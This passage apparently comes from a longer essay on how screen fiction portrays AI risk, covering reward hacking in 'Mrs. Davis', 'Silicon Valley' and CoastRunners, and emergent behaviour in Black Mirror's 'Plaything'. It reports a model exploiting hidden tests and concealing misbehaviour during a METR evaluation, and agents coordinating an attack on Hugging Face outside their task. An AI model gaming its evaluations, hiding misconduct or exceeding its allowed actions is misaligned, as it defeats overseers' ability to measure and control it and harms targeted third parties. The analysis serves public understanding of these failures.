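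Eden also observes that critics attack film plots and think they have refuted the researchers. Some have attributed those plots to writers who had explicitly rejected them. He exempts *2001* and *Ex Machina* as subtler and more rational, but Garland complained about viewers who saw only an evil robot, which suggests that a subtle film can leave the same impression.

The film does at least show people losing control of a machine, which helped it in Noessel's ranking. A soldier from the future explains that the military trusted Skynet to run its defences, and that Skynet then decided all people were a threat. That explanation doesn't require hatred. Eden himself mentions theorists who think a drive for self-preservation could emerge in an AI without anyone programming it. A machine with such a drive might fight anyone who tried to switch it off.

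People who expect a dangerous machine to be hostile may relax when it is polite. But a viewer could also conclude from *The Terminator* that nobody should hand nuclear weapons over to a computer, which is sensible whether or not the computer is hostile. The general in charge at NORAD liked the same message in *WarGames*. Lasker recalls him complaining that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out of the loop so that it could move faster.

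This defence works best for people who remember the plot. Somebody who sees only Schwarzenegger's face above a newspaper article learns nothing about who gave Skynet control of the weapons, so Eden's complaint is justified for that reader.

### One film among hundreds

Reagan spent 183 weekends at Camp David and usually watched two films on each, according to the Los Angeles Times, or roughly 360 in all. Weinberg, who watched hundreds with him, wrote in The Washington Times that *WarGames* was the only one he knew to have affected Reagan's thinking as president, and that even it reinforced his views instead of changing them. The Los Angeles Times also reports that Reagan once left a briefing book unopened before an international summit because *The Sound of Music* was on television, so a film could affect his preparation without persuading him of anything.

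The story of *WarGames* shows that a film can lead a president to ask about a real danger, but not how often this happens, because few people write about the films that prompted no questions. Such stories also depend on memory and on people who enjoy telling them. Weinberg and Kaplan disagree about who asked the famous question, and within days of Biden's order, several headlines had credited *Dead Reckoning* with more influence than the aide who watched it with him did.

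Dated documents could help establish how much *WarGames* mattered. If a memo from the spring of 1983 already proposed adding computers to the 1977 directive, the film at most sped up the change. If a memo from late June gave the president's question as the reason for adding them, Kaplan's account would be much stronger. Drafts of Biden's order from before and after his weekend at Camp David would allow a similar test, if someone could establish which weekend it was.

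## Mrs. Davis: reward hacking as a plot

*Mrs. Davis*, an eight-episode comedy that Damon Lindelof and Tara Hernandez made for the streaming service Peacock in 2023, tries to portray a machine that does harm while pursuing a goal its makers gave it. Such a machine is harder to film than an obvious villain like Skynet. In the show, an algorithm that guides more than half the world's population sends a nun to destroy the Holy Grail, and the last episode traces the quest to a restaurant chain's promise to satisfy its customers. The algorithm's creator says it is "gaming" that promise. Engineers call something similar reward hacking, though the term fits only part of the plot.

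### A perfect score

Suppose a company builds an app to look after its customers and scores it by the percentage who are satisfied. Of 100 customers, 80 are satisfied, so the score is 80%. The company wants the app to deal with the other 20 customers' complaints, but the app drops those customers from the count. The score rises to 100% because all 80 customers still counted are satisfied.

The company wants to provide good service, and it uses the share of satisfied customers as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. This is sensible because better service usually satisfies more people. Here the proxy differs from the goal because the score no longer covers 20 people whose problems remain. If the app annoyed another 30 customers and dropped them too, the service would be worse, but the score would stay at 100%, with 50 satisfied customers out of 50.

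Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure people use to train or judge a system without doing what they wanted the measure to capture. A program that tries many actions and repeats whichever ones raise its score could end up dropping customers who complain, if it has the power to drop them. The app therefore doesn't have to dislike those customers, misunderstand the word "satisfied", or know that it is cheating.

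### The Grail and the chicken wings

Hernandez and Lindelof had the idea in early 2020, when Hernandez joked that she wished an app would tell them what to do, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The creators of ‘Mrs. Davis’ have a radical idea for AI* (2023). In the series, Mrs. Davis talks to its users through earpieces, sets them good deeds and rewards them with digital wings. Sister Simone (Betty Gilpin) blames it for her father's death. It offers to switch itself off if she finds and destroys the Grail.

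In the finale, Simone tracks down Joy (Ashley Romans), who wrote the original code as an app for Buffalo Wild Wings, a real American chicken-wing chain. Joy hoped to use a popular brand to reward people for helping one another, but the chain turned her down. According to Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Ending Explained*, she then removed the company's information and released the code to the public. Other programmers presumably altered it, and nobody designed what it became. This brings the story close to emergent behaviour, the subject of *Black Mirror*'s "Plaything".

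Joy had also given the code the first page of the chain's employee manual, which calls 100% customer satisfaction "our Holy Grail". She tells Simone that the code found this impossible, so it is "gaming for that by taking your holy bowl out of the equation". Simone says this is dumb, and Joy replies that algorithms are "super dumb". Johnston (2023) quotes the dialogue in *Mrs. Davis Perfected the Mystery Box Show*.

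But destroying the Grail, a bowl, wouldn't satisfy any customers, so the share of satisfied users would stay the same. Simone's success could raise a score only if the algorithm counted its unmet goals and had listed the Grail among them. Destroying it would then remove a failure from the count, much as the customer app removes people who complain. Joy doesn't mention such a score, and her explanation also requires the algorithm to have mistaken a figure of speech for an instruction about a real object.

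Several reviewers therefore described the whole quest as a misunderstanding. TVLine's *Mrs. Davis Director Breaks Down That Finale Reveal* attributes it to an algorithm "misinterpreting marketing copy", and SYFY Wire's *The Buffalo Wild Wings Connection Explained in Mrs. Davis* gives a similar explanation. Joy lends this reading some support when she tells Simone that algorithms misinterpret things all the time, according to SYFY Wire's *The Ending of Peacock's Mrs. Davis Explained*.

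A misreading and a reward hack need different fixes. If the manual had called total satisfaction "our aim" instead of "our Holy Grail", Simone would have had no quest. Clearer wording wouldn't fix the app that drops complainers, because its behavior doesn't come from a misreading.

Joy may also be wrong, since Popsugar's *“Mrs. Davis”'s Absolutely Bonkers Ending, Explained* describes her explanation as a guess. The Los Angeles Times describes a different explanation from earlier in the series, that Mrs. Davis regularly invents quests to keep its users engrossed and often chooses the Grail because the story is so common in its data. This is easier to believe of a system trained on human writing, and it doesn't depend on a misread manual. It also suggests a measure, users' attention, that could rise while their lives got worse.

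The wings and the "expiration dates" are leftovers from the restaurant app. The writers pored over the chain's employee handbook for details like these, as they told Connolly, in *How the Mrs. Davis Finale Got Its Wings*. Simone's former boyfriend, Wiley, took a shortcut to his wings by accepting an expiration date, on which he is supposed to die. An expiry date is harmless on a coupon, but not when it applies to a person. (Wiley survives, so even this turns out to be less sinister than it looks.)

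A system can also keep pursuing a goal in a setting where it no longer makes sense. That is a real problem, but it isn't reward hacking. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on game levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent still headed for the far end. It had been rewarded for getting the coin but had learned to go to the end of the level, whereas the customer app does what its score rewards.

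### A lie and a field of pianos

*Mrs. Davis* contains a better example of reward hacking than the quest. Simone's mother, Celeste, suspects that her husband faked his death with Simone's help, and the algorithm tells her she is right. Primetimer's *Mrs. Davis, Beau Is Afraid, and the Year of Controlling Mothers* points out that the algorithm lies because this is what Celeste wants to hear, not to torment Simone. Celeste gets a satisfying answer, but the lie helps keep her estranged from her daughter, which is not what Joy intended when she set out to help people.

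In the second episode, a widower tells Simone that he longs to hear his late wife's piano again. Simone promises to pray for him and forgets. Mrs. Davis fills a field with pianos and lets him find the right one, a scene that Reactor discusses at length. Here, satisfying the man also helps him, so the scene shows why Joy might have chosen satisfaction as a measure.

The same measure that helps the widower rewards the algorithm for lying to Celeste. Fixing the manual would have spared Simone her quest, but the algorithm would still have lied to Celeste. Simone nearly explains the problem when she decides that the app's purpose was to satisfy people, not to care about them.

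### Son of Anton and the broom

The HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* has a neater example in "RussFest", the sixth episode of its final season, first shown in December 2019. Programmers at a start-up called Pied Piper are rushing to get a network ready for a music festival. One of them, Gilfoyle (Martin Starr), asks his AI, Son of Anton, to debug some code, and it deletes the code instead. Morrow's *AI can get you hamburgers, thousands of them if you’re not careful* quotes his guess that, for the AI, the most efficient way to remove every bug "was to get rid of all the software". MEAWW quotes him as saying "best way" instead of "most efficient way", but in both versions he calls this technically and statistically correct.

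If the AI was scored on the number of bugs left, zero was the best possible score. Programmers have good reason to count bugs, because code with fewer of them usually works better. But deleting the program also brings the count to zero, and it leaves them with nothing to run. Richard Hendricks, the company's founder, bans the AI from further work.

Gilfoyle had also told the AI to find cheap burgers for lunch, and 4,000 pounds of raw beef patties arrived. The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley takes a late series gamble* (2019) calls this a "literal interpretation" of the order. The joke works whether the AI misread the request, missing that people wanted to eat the burgers that day, or hacked its reward by buying raw meat in bulk to minimise the price of each burger.

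Like Joy, Gilfoyle is guessing. He says he will never know for sure because neural networks are "sort of a black box". Engineers often can't read a network's reasons from its inner workings, but he could still test his guess by giving the AI a copy of the code and a new score that counts every missing function as a bug. If the AI then repaired the copy instead of deleting it, his explanation would look much more likely.

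In an older story, "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a servant also follows orders to a disastrous result. Goethe told it in a poem of 1797, and Disney animated it in *Fantasia* (1940) with Mickey Mouse as the apprentice. While the sorcerer is away, the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water. The broom keeps going after the tub is full, and the apprentice doesn't know how to stop it. He chops it up, but the pieces keep fetching water until the sorcerer returns and stops the flood.

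In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the broom does exactly what the apprentice wants until the tub is full. The flood would earn a high score if the broom were judged by the number of pails it fetched, but the apprentice's mistake is to give an order with no stopping point when he has no way to cancel it. A broom that was hacking its reward might carry the same pail in and out of the door all day, scoring a point each time and never filling the tub. In the story, the fault also lies with an amateur, since the sorcerer would have had no trouble.

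### A boat race and a capability test

Experts can make this mistake too. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned by trial and error to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed a high score would reflect good racing, so they included the game in an internal test of how well AI systems race.

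The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, without finishing the course.

In CoastRunners, the agent earned more by staying in the lagoon than by racing. *Case Study* (Broadview Press, 2025), from a textbook on AI and values, describes the score as a proxy for winning. This made sense for human players because they hit the targets on their way to the finish. Google DeepMind (2020) explains more generally that rewarding intermediate steps can make a task easier to learn, but can also change which behaviour earns the most.

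OpenAI suggested training agents to imitate people, most of whom would try to finish the race, or asking people to judge how well the agent was playing. A very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the agent from circling. But people's approval is also a proxy, and chatbots trained on users' preferences can learn to flatter those users, which is close to what Mrs. Davis does to Celeste.

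Nearly ten years later, the problem appeared in a test of a far more capable system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was trying to measure the model's "50% time horizon" on software tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

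METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, and the estimate depended heavily on how it treated these attempts.

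| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it avoided, while counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

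METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals based on other test results, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

The boat agent had only a score to go by and no instruction to finish the race. GPT-5.6 Sol did some things its rules prohibited, and METR also noted a tendency to conceal misbehaviour. It is hard to attribute all of this to misunderstanding, though it doesn't show malice. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

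### What a faithful story needs

In a story about reward hacking, the audience has to know what the machine's score measures. Otherwise they can't distinguish a hack from disobedience, or from the result of conflicting orders, as with HAL in Clarke's novel. They also need to see why a sensible person would have chosen that measure. If it looks like a foolish choice, they may conclude that competent designers would avoid the problem. But OpenAI's choice of a game score looked reasonable until its boat-racing agent found that it could earn points by circling in a lagoon instead of finishing the race.

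The machine must then score well by doing something its designers reject. A boat that sinks before it hits a target has simply failed. Finally, the plot can't depend on the machine being malicious or stupid. If it hates people, the hatred explains the harm and the measure hardly matters. If it is too stupid to do the job, viewers will expect a cleverer machine to behave better. But GPT-5.6 Sol needed considerable skill to cheat the way it did.

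| Case | Measure | Reason to choose it | High score that designers would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grail quest | None that Joy mentions | None given | None, since no customer is more satisfied |
| Lie to Celeste | User satisfaction | People who get help are usually satisfied | Celeste likes the answer, but it is false |
| Deleted software | Bugs remaining, if Gilfoyle is right | Fewer bugs usually mean better code | No bugs, and no program |
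| Enchanted broom | None | None | None, only a flood |
| Boat agent | Points for hitting targets | Racers hit targets on the way to the finish | More points than people, without finishing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks passed | Passing normally takes the skill being tested | Passes gained by exploiting the test |

The Grail quest, which the finale presents as the result of "gaming", is therefore one of the weaker examples of reward hacking. Son of Anton's deleted code is among the best, though it takes only a few lines of dialogue.

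### What comedy gains and loses

Comedy suits reward hacking because the audience has to notice the difference between what people wanted and what they measured to get the joke. Gilfoyle explains reward hacking in one sentence about bugs and software. A comedy also doesn't need a frightening villain, so its writers have less reason to give the machine a motive such as hatred. Owen Harris, who directed the finale of *Mrs. Davis*, told TVLine that films about AI usually have something sinister lurking in them and that he finds the eventual explanation anticlimactic. In *Mrs. Davis*, the explanation is a chicken-wing app, and the anticlimax is the joke.

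But the joke can also suggest that the machine is harmless because its goal is silly. Lindelof told Connolly that he and Hernandez liked the idea of something "super pretentious" that turns out to be "just stupid". Gilpin told Uproxx that the two had talked to her about how AI "is not very smart". Some reviewers took the portrayal as a claim about real AI. Johnston found a message in the finale about why AI "isn't the looming threat people think it is". In *“Mrs. Davis” thoughts, Season One, Episode Eight*, Collins (2023) welcomed Joy's remark about dumb algorithms and described real AI systems as moronic programs that plagiarise Wikipedia and draw people with 17 fingers.

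The plot doesn't support Johnston's conclusion. Mrs. Davis has a ridiculous reason for wanting the Grail destroyed, but Looper's *The Ending Of Mrs. Davis Explained* notes that the AI correctly identifies Simone as the person who can do it. People depend on the AI so heavily that its shutdown throws the world into confusion. A system this capable could do enormous damage pursuing a silly goal. Collins's description was a fair joke about the image generators of 2023, but it doesn't fit a model that can extract a hidden answer from its own test.

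*Silicon Valley* eventually treats the danger more seriously. Richard combines his own code with a version of Son of Anton, and the network suddenly works better than ever. In the last episode, according to The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley goes big and goes home*, the programmers face the possibility of ending the world instead of improving it.

Comedy also tends to make the failure obvious at once. Nobody could overlook 4,000 pounds of beef, whereas a real reward hack can pass for success if people look only at the score. OpenAI's researchers could watch their boat going in circles, but METR had to find the cheating among the model's results. If it had missed those attempts, it would have counted them as successes and arrived at the highest of its three estimates. A comedy could show this by delaying the discovery. The company might celebrate its app's first perfect satisfaction score before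 one of the 20 missing customers turns up to complain.

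## Black Mirror's "Plaything": emergent behaviour as a plot

The algorithm in *Mrs. Davis* becomes something nobody designed, but the series spends little time on how. In "Plaything", an April 2025 episode of Netflix's *Black Mirror*, the same kind of change makes up most of the plot. Creatures in a computer game multiply, develop a language and, forty years later, take over the state's computers. *Black Mirror*'s creator, Charlie Brooker, wrote the episode, and David Slade directed it.

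Scientists call behaviour emergent when a system shows it as a whole but nobody wrote it into the parts or the rules. Unlike reward hacking, which requires a score for the machine to exploit, emergence requires only parts that affect one another.

### Three cells in a row

The mathematician John Conway devised the best-known example, the Game of Life, in 1970. It has no players. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step all the cells change at once, according to these rules:

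- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- Any other live cell dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

Suppose three live cells lie in a row on an otherwise dead grid.

| Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| ○ ○ ○ | ○ ● ○ | ○ ○ ○ |
| ● ● ● | ○ ● ○ | ● ● ● |
| ○ ○ ○ | ○ ● ○ | ○ ○ ○ |

In the first step, the middle cell has two live neighbours and survives. The cells at either end have only one each, so they die. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they come alive, and the row becomes a column. In the second step, the column becomes a row again in the same way. The pattern will keep flipping for ever, although none of the rules specifies this.

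The glider, a pattern of five cells, reappears in the same shape one square further along a diagonal after four steps, so it seems to crawl across the grid even though no cell moves. Enthusiasts have built working computers inside the Game of Life out of gliders and other patterns.

Nobody planned the glider, but anyone with a pencil can work out why it moves, and hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. The glider shows that behaviour can be unplanned without any experience behind it. It doesn't prove that an emergent system could never be conscious, because if a computer program can have experiences, a large enough Life grid could run that program.

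### Sudden abilities in language models

Researchers who study language models have used "emergent" in a second sense. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) uses it for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply.

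Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it has the same independent chance of getting each token right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that chance raised to the tenth power.

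| Accuracy per token | Average number right out of ten | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Between the top and bottom rows, accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter, while accuracy on whole answers rises more than eightfold. A graph of the last column would make it look as if the model had suddenly learned something. When Schaeffer and his colleagues marked GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the improvement with model size looked smooth. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing marking might hide gradual progress.

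Some jumps in ability may remain even when marking gives partial credit. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, reported that even with such marking, models perform no better than chance on certain tasks until their general error in predicting text falls below a threshold. Whole-answer accuracy also matters to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The dispute has narrowed but remains open in 2026. Marking explains some of the jumps, but it is not clear that it explains all of them, and it is still hard to predict what a larger model will be able to do.

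The dispute is about how abilities grow. A model that could suddenly add three-digit numbers would puzzle forecasters, but the new ability wouldn't be a reason to think it had started to feel anything.

### Forty years of Thronglets

"Plaything" opens in 2034, when the police arrest an ageing recluse, Cameron Walker (Peter Capaldi), for shoplifting. TV Obsessive's *Black Mirror S7E4 Recap* (2025) notes that he wants to be caught, and that his DNA links him to an unsolved murder. His explanation to the police begins in 1994, when he was a nervous young reviewer (Lewis Gribben) for the magazine *PC Zone* and a programmer called Colin Ritman (Will Poulter) showed him a game full of small yellow creatures called Thronglets. According to nss magazine, Colin describes them as the first life forms in history with a fully digital biology.

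Cameron steals the game and raises the Thronglets at home, where they multiply and chirp to one another in their own language. After taking LSD he finds he can understand them, and he starts buying the computer equipment he believes they are asking for. A drug dealer known as Lump discovers the game and kills scores of them for fun, so Cameron strangles him. Over the following decades he fills his flat with computers and fits a socket into his own head to connect himself to the creatures.

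At the police station, Cameron draws a symbol and shows it to a security camera. The symbol gives the Thronglets control of the state's central computer, which broadcasts a signal, and everyone around him collapses. He says the signal will merge people with the Thronglets and end human conflict.

The episode leaves some doubt about whether the Thronglets feel anything. *Let's Delve into Black Mirror's Ambiguous Ending to 'Plaything'* (Hatchett, 2025), on Netflix's website, calls them sentient without qualification. But the character who says so in the episode has a mental breakdown and wipes the code, and the other witness, Cameron, learned their language while on LSD. Social Ketchup's *Black Mirror 7 episode 4 review* found it unclear whether Cameron was delusional or enlightened.

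The ending makes it hard to believe that Cameron imagined everything, because the symbol works on a computer and on people who have taken no drugs. It shows that the Thronglets are powerful, but not that they feel anything, since a program without feelings could have done the same things.

### What Brooker says he meant

According to mobilegamer.biz's *Charlie Brooker's Black Mirror game showcases Netflix's new direction* (2025), Brooker told reporters that for the episode he imagined something between *SimCity*, in which players run a city, and *The Sims*, in which they run the lives of simulated people. He called it a riff on "the things people do to The Sims", with an AI component. He also told Hatchett that he was drawing on how much parental concern a person can project onto a thing "only a few pixels high". At one point he thought the Thronglets shouldn't be too cute, but they ended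 up very cute.

These remarks are about players, and they would be true even if no program ever had an experience, because people can feel protective towards pixels that feel nothing. Netflix released a real *Thronglets* game on the same day as the episode, and anyone who feels guilty about neglecting its creatures has had this reaction. Brooker said he couldn't tell whether the episode was great advertising for the game or "a terrible warning".

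That was a joke about the game. In Michigan Public's *'Black Mirror' creator pulls from reality in dystopian season 7, out now* (2025), Brooker says that he isn't trying to influence policy, and that he gets confused when people call the show a warning because he sees it more as worrying in an entertaining way. He has plenty of worries about AI, and describes it as potentially terrifying in The News Agents' *Charlie Brooker on anxiety, AI and Black Mirror* (2025), but he says there that the series exists to "predominantly entertain".

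At a Netflix event to promote the season, Brooker said that the programme-makers "put desirable-looking tech out there" and show people messing things up on their own. He had earlier mentioned a newly unveiled robot horse that resembled the machines in his episode "Metalhead". "We made it clear it wasn't a good idea, and they ignored us," he said. James Cameron said almost the same about *The Terminator* and was serious. Brooker was joking, so by Searle's standard he doesn't have to support the remark with evidence.

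He told NPR that he does not work with scientists or computer experts, partly because he fears they would tell him he had got it all wrong, though he still wants his technology to feel tangible.

He told NPR that the problem in almost every episode is a human who misuses something, while the technology is a neutral tool. In "Plaything", that describes Lump's cruelty and Cameron's devotion, but the Thronglets are not neutral tools, because they have their own plan for humanity.

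Brooker wanted viewers to decide whether the ending is good or bad. CarterMatt's *Black Mirror season 7*, citing an interview in *Entertainment Weekly*, reports that in the original script people woke up and opened their eyes. The cast disagree about the version on screen. Gribben thinks that Cameron has enslaved everyone to be peaceful, while Poulter thinks the message is to treat others as we would like to be treated. Den of Geek's *Black Mirror Season 7 Episode 4 Review* leaves open whether the signal upgraded humanity or wiped it out. Gribben could be right even if the Thronglets feel nothing, but Poulter's lesson applies to them only if they can be mistreated.

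### Agents that organised themselves

A real case of unplanned coordination came to light sixteen months after the episode. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) on cybersecurity problems. It had intended each agent to work separately, but they began exchanging messages, and 688 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an online library of AI software. In August, investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had coordinated without human intervention.

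According to The Standard's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack, says report*, one agent gave the others hundreds of instructions, although nobody had set it up to lead. Some agents running low on computing credits used what they had left on tests that would help the group. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but nearly all of them took part anyway.

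Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that agents described "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm". David Rein, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the investigation, wrote that the agents had developed their own dialect and hierarchy, and that there had been "a complex mini-society of AIs" on OpenAI's systems. This sounds very similar to the Thronglets, who are collectively called the Throng.

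The agents, though, gave up only computing credit or success at their own task. The word "sacrificing" is weak evidence that they felt any loss, since language models imitate how people write. Xataka's *700 agentes de OpenAI participaron en el ataque a Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the agents' coordination began from a misunderstanding of how the test would score them. The article says this was not a rebellion of the machines, and cites a caution from Ethan Mollick, a popular writer on AI, that attributing human motives to the agents can make it harder to understand what happened and why.

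The investigators' methods are also a reason for some caution. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any.

The incident is still serious. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was alarmed by what the agents did together rather than by any feelings they might have had.

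### Which steps could happen

The early part of "Plaything" has a real precedent in the 1996 game *Creatures*. Players looked after furry animals called norns and tried to breed them, but had only limited control because neural networks and simulated bodily systems regulated the norns' behaviour. The box carried a sticker reading "Digital DNA Enclosed". Portside's *Plaything*, a repost of a *Guardian* article, describes *Creatures* as a likelier model for Thronglets than the Tamagotchi, the keychain pet that most reviewers mention, though Brooker has named both.

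Programs have also invented simple languages. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, put simulated agents in a small two-dimensional world and trained them on tasks that required cooperation. The agents began to communicate in streams of arbitrary symbols with a consistent vocabulary and syntax. This is closer to the Thronglets' chirping than the OpenAI agents' dialect is, because the OpenAI agents had learned from human language before the test began.

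| Step in the plot | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The creatures breed, and nobody designs each one | Demonstrated | *Creatures* worked this way in 1996 |
| A player becomes attached to them | Demonstrated | Tamagotchi owners did |
| They develop a language | Demonstrated in a simple form | Mordatch and Abbeel's agents did so in a very small world |
| LSD lets Cameron understand it | Asserted for the story | A drug can't supply the meaning of an unknown code |
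| They persuade him to buy equipment | Conceivable | People already act on advice from software |
| More hardware makes them far cleverer | Conceivable | Larger models are usually more capable, but a program must be able to use the extra power |
| They have feelings | Asserted for the story | Nothing they do settles it, and no accepted test exists |
| They connect with Cameron's mind through a socket | Asserted for the story | Real implants exchange limited signals with the brain |
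| They break into outside computers | Demonstrated | OpenAI's agents did this in 2026 |
| One drawing gives them the state's central computer | Conceivable | Software that reads images can have flaws, but such complete control is a large leap |
| A broadcast merges them with humanity | Asserted for the story | Nobody knows of any way a sound could do this |

Colin announces that the creatures are alive before they have done much, so everything they do afterwards seems to confirm it. The plot's realistic steps may also make the creatures' feelings easier to believe, as the accurate spacecraft in *2001* may have done for HAL's breakdown.

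### From "unplanned" to "awake"

Stories about emergence probably distort it most often by treating unplanned behaviour as a sign that the machine has become sentient. Noessel often found this accidental sentience in screen stories. In "Plaything", the Thronglets' language could be as mindless as a glider in Conway's Game of Life, but it comes across as evidence that Colin was right about them.

The Social Ketchup reviewer goes further, writing that the episode isn't asking whether AI can become sentient because "it assumes it will". This treats a fact about the story as a prediction about AI, since the episode depicts, at most, sentient creatures in one imaginary game.

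The mistake has a reasonable basis. A machine that displays "I am sad" because a programmer typed those words and told it to display them gives no evidence of sadness. If nobody typed them, the words seem to come from the machine itself. But the machine may be repeating a pattern from its training text, or its rules may produce the words as a side effect, as Conway's rules produce the glider. People therefore still need some positive reason to take an unplanned sentence as a sign of feeling.

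*Westworld*, an HBO series that began in 2016, depends heavily on this inference. Its androids, called hosts, follow scripts in a theme park until an update lets traces of old memories affect their gestures, and some of them begin to stray. At the end of the first season, a host called Maeve, who has spent weeks organising her escape, learns that someone programmed her to escape. She boards the train out anyway, then gets off to look for her daughter. Viewers are likely to take this as her first free choice, because it departs from the plan she has just seen. It could equally be a fault, or part of a longer script that she hasn't seen. The characters also have a theory that memory and suffering lead to consciousness, but the audience can tell that the theory is working mostly because the hosts disobey.

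Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) separates emergent behaviour from consciousness more clearly. Theodore (Joaquin Phoenix) buys an operating system advertised as a consciousness. He later learns that the system, who names herself Samantha, is talking to thousands of other people and is in love with 641 of them. She finally leaves with the other operating systems, which no company would have planned. By then, Scarlett Johansson's voice has had most of the film to persuade viewers that Samantha is conscious, so their belief doesn't depend on her departure. An advertisement is weak evidence of consciousness, but the film at least states its premise openly. A writer could remove the consciousness from *Her* and still have a story in which thousands of programs unexpectedly stop work at the same time.

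### Writing a machine that isn't awake

In *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, a newsletter published on 30 October 2026, the science-fiction writer Charlie Jane Anders says that when she mentions an AI she has invented, people ask how it comments on ChatGPT, though it usually doesn't. She fears that stories about machines with feelings help convince the public that technology companies are about to build such machines, and she asked Ted Chiang what to do about it. Chiang is a prominent critic of generative AI and the author of *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, a novella about artificial sentience.

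Chiang answered that no writer can guarantee that readers will understand a story correctly, and that "you cannot adjust for readers who are arbitrarily bad at reading". He still suggested that a writer could make the failings of language models the subject, or invent an AI whose solutions to climate change are all terrible. A writer who wants a sentient machine could set the story in the distant future, an alternative past or an invented world, or explain the machine's scientific basis carefully enough to make clear that it isn't a language model.

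Martha Wells had already done some of this in *The Murderbot Diaries*, a far-future book series that Apple adapted for television in 2025. Murderbot is a security guard, part machine and part human tissue, that hacks the device its owners use to control it. In Scientific American's *We're Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, she says that "Murderbot is a machine intelligence, and ChatGPT is not". In her view, language models match patterns of words and have no sentient intelligence. She suspects that fictional machine intelligences have helped convince people that real ones already exist, and that companies take advantage of the human habit of treating responsive objects as people.

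Her description conflates intelligence with sentience. Most people would call it intelligent when agents divide up work and follow a leader, so "pattern matching" understates what such systems can do. That doesn't show that they are sentient, and her distinction between Murderbot and ChatGPT may well be right on that point. Her suspicion about fiction's influence is also plausible, but the surveys of viewers haven't confirmed it.

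One useful technique in her books is to give feelings their own cause. She explains that Murderbot suffers from anxiety and depression because it relies on human neural tissue. ART, a spaceship's AI in the same series, has no such tissue and doesn't suffer this way. Readers may doubt the biology, but they have no reason to think Murderbot feels anxious merely because it disobeyed its programming.

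Chiang's advice about explaining the science suggests a scene that "Plaything" could have used. Colin might run two copies of his game side by side and change one rule in the second, so that its creatures no longer gain anything by signalling to one another. Their singing would die out while the creatures in the first copy kept singing. Viewers would see that the language came from a rule about signals and that nobody had needed to bring the creatures to life to produce it. This wouldn't prove that the creatures felt nothing, since human feelings also have causes.

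His terrible climate solutions suggest a plot with no character to feel sorry for, so few viewers would wonder whether the AI systems have feelings. A government asks fifty AI systems for separate plans to cut emissions. Each system can read the others' drafts and copies whatever most of them favour, until all fifty recommend the same useless dam. Nobody planned the agreement, but ministers mistake it for independent confirmation, and the harm is real.

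When machines in a story talk about themselves, the writer can show what their words refer to. If an agent writes that it is sacrificing itself for the others, the next shot might show a credit balance falling to zero. A character can also ask whether the machine feels anything and get an honest "I don't know", which is more or less what Dave tells the BBC interviewer in *2001*. Appearance and sound matter too, as Ava's face and sounds did in *Ex Machina*. The Thronglets would attract less sympathy for the same behaviour if they didn't have big eyes and tiny overalls.

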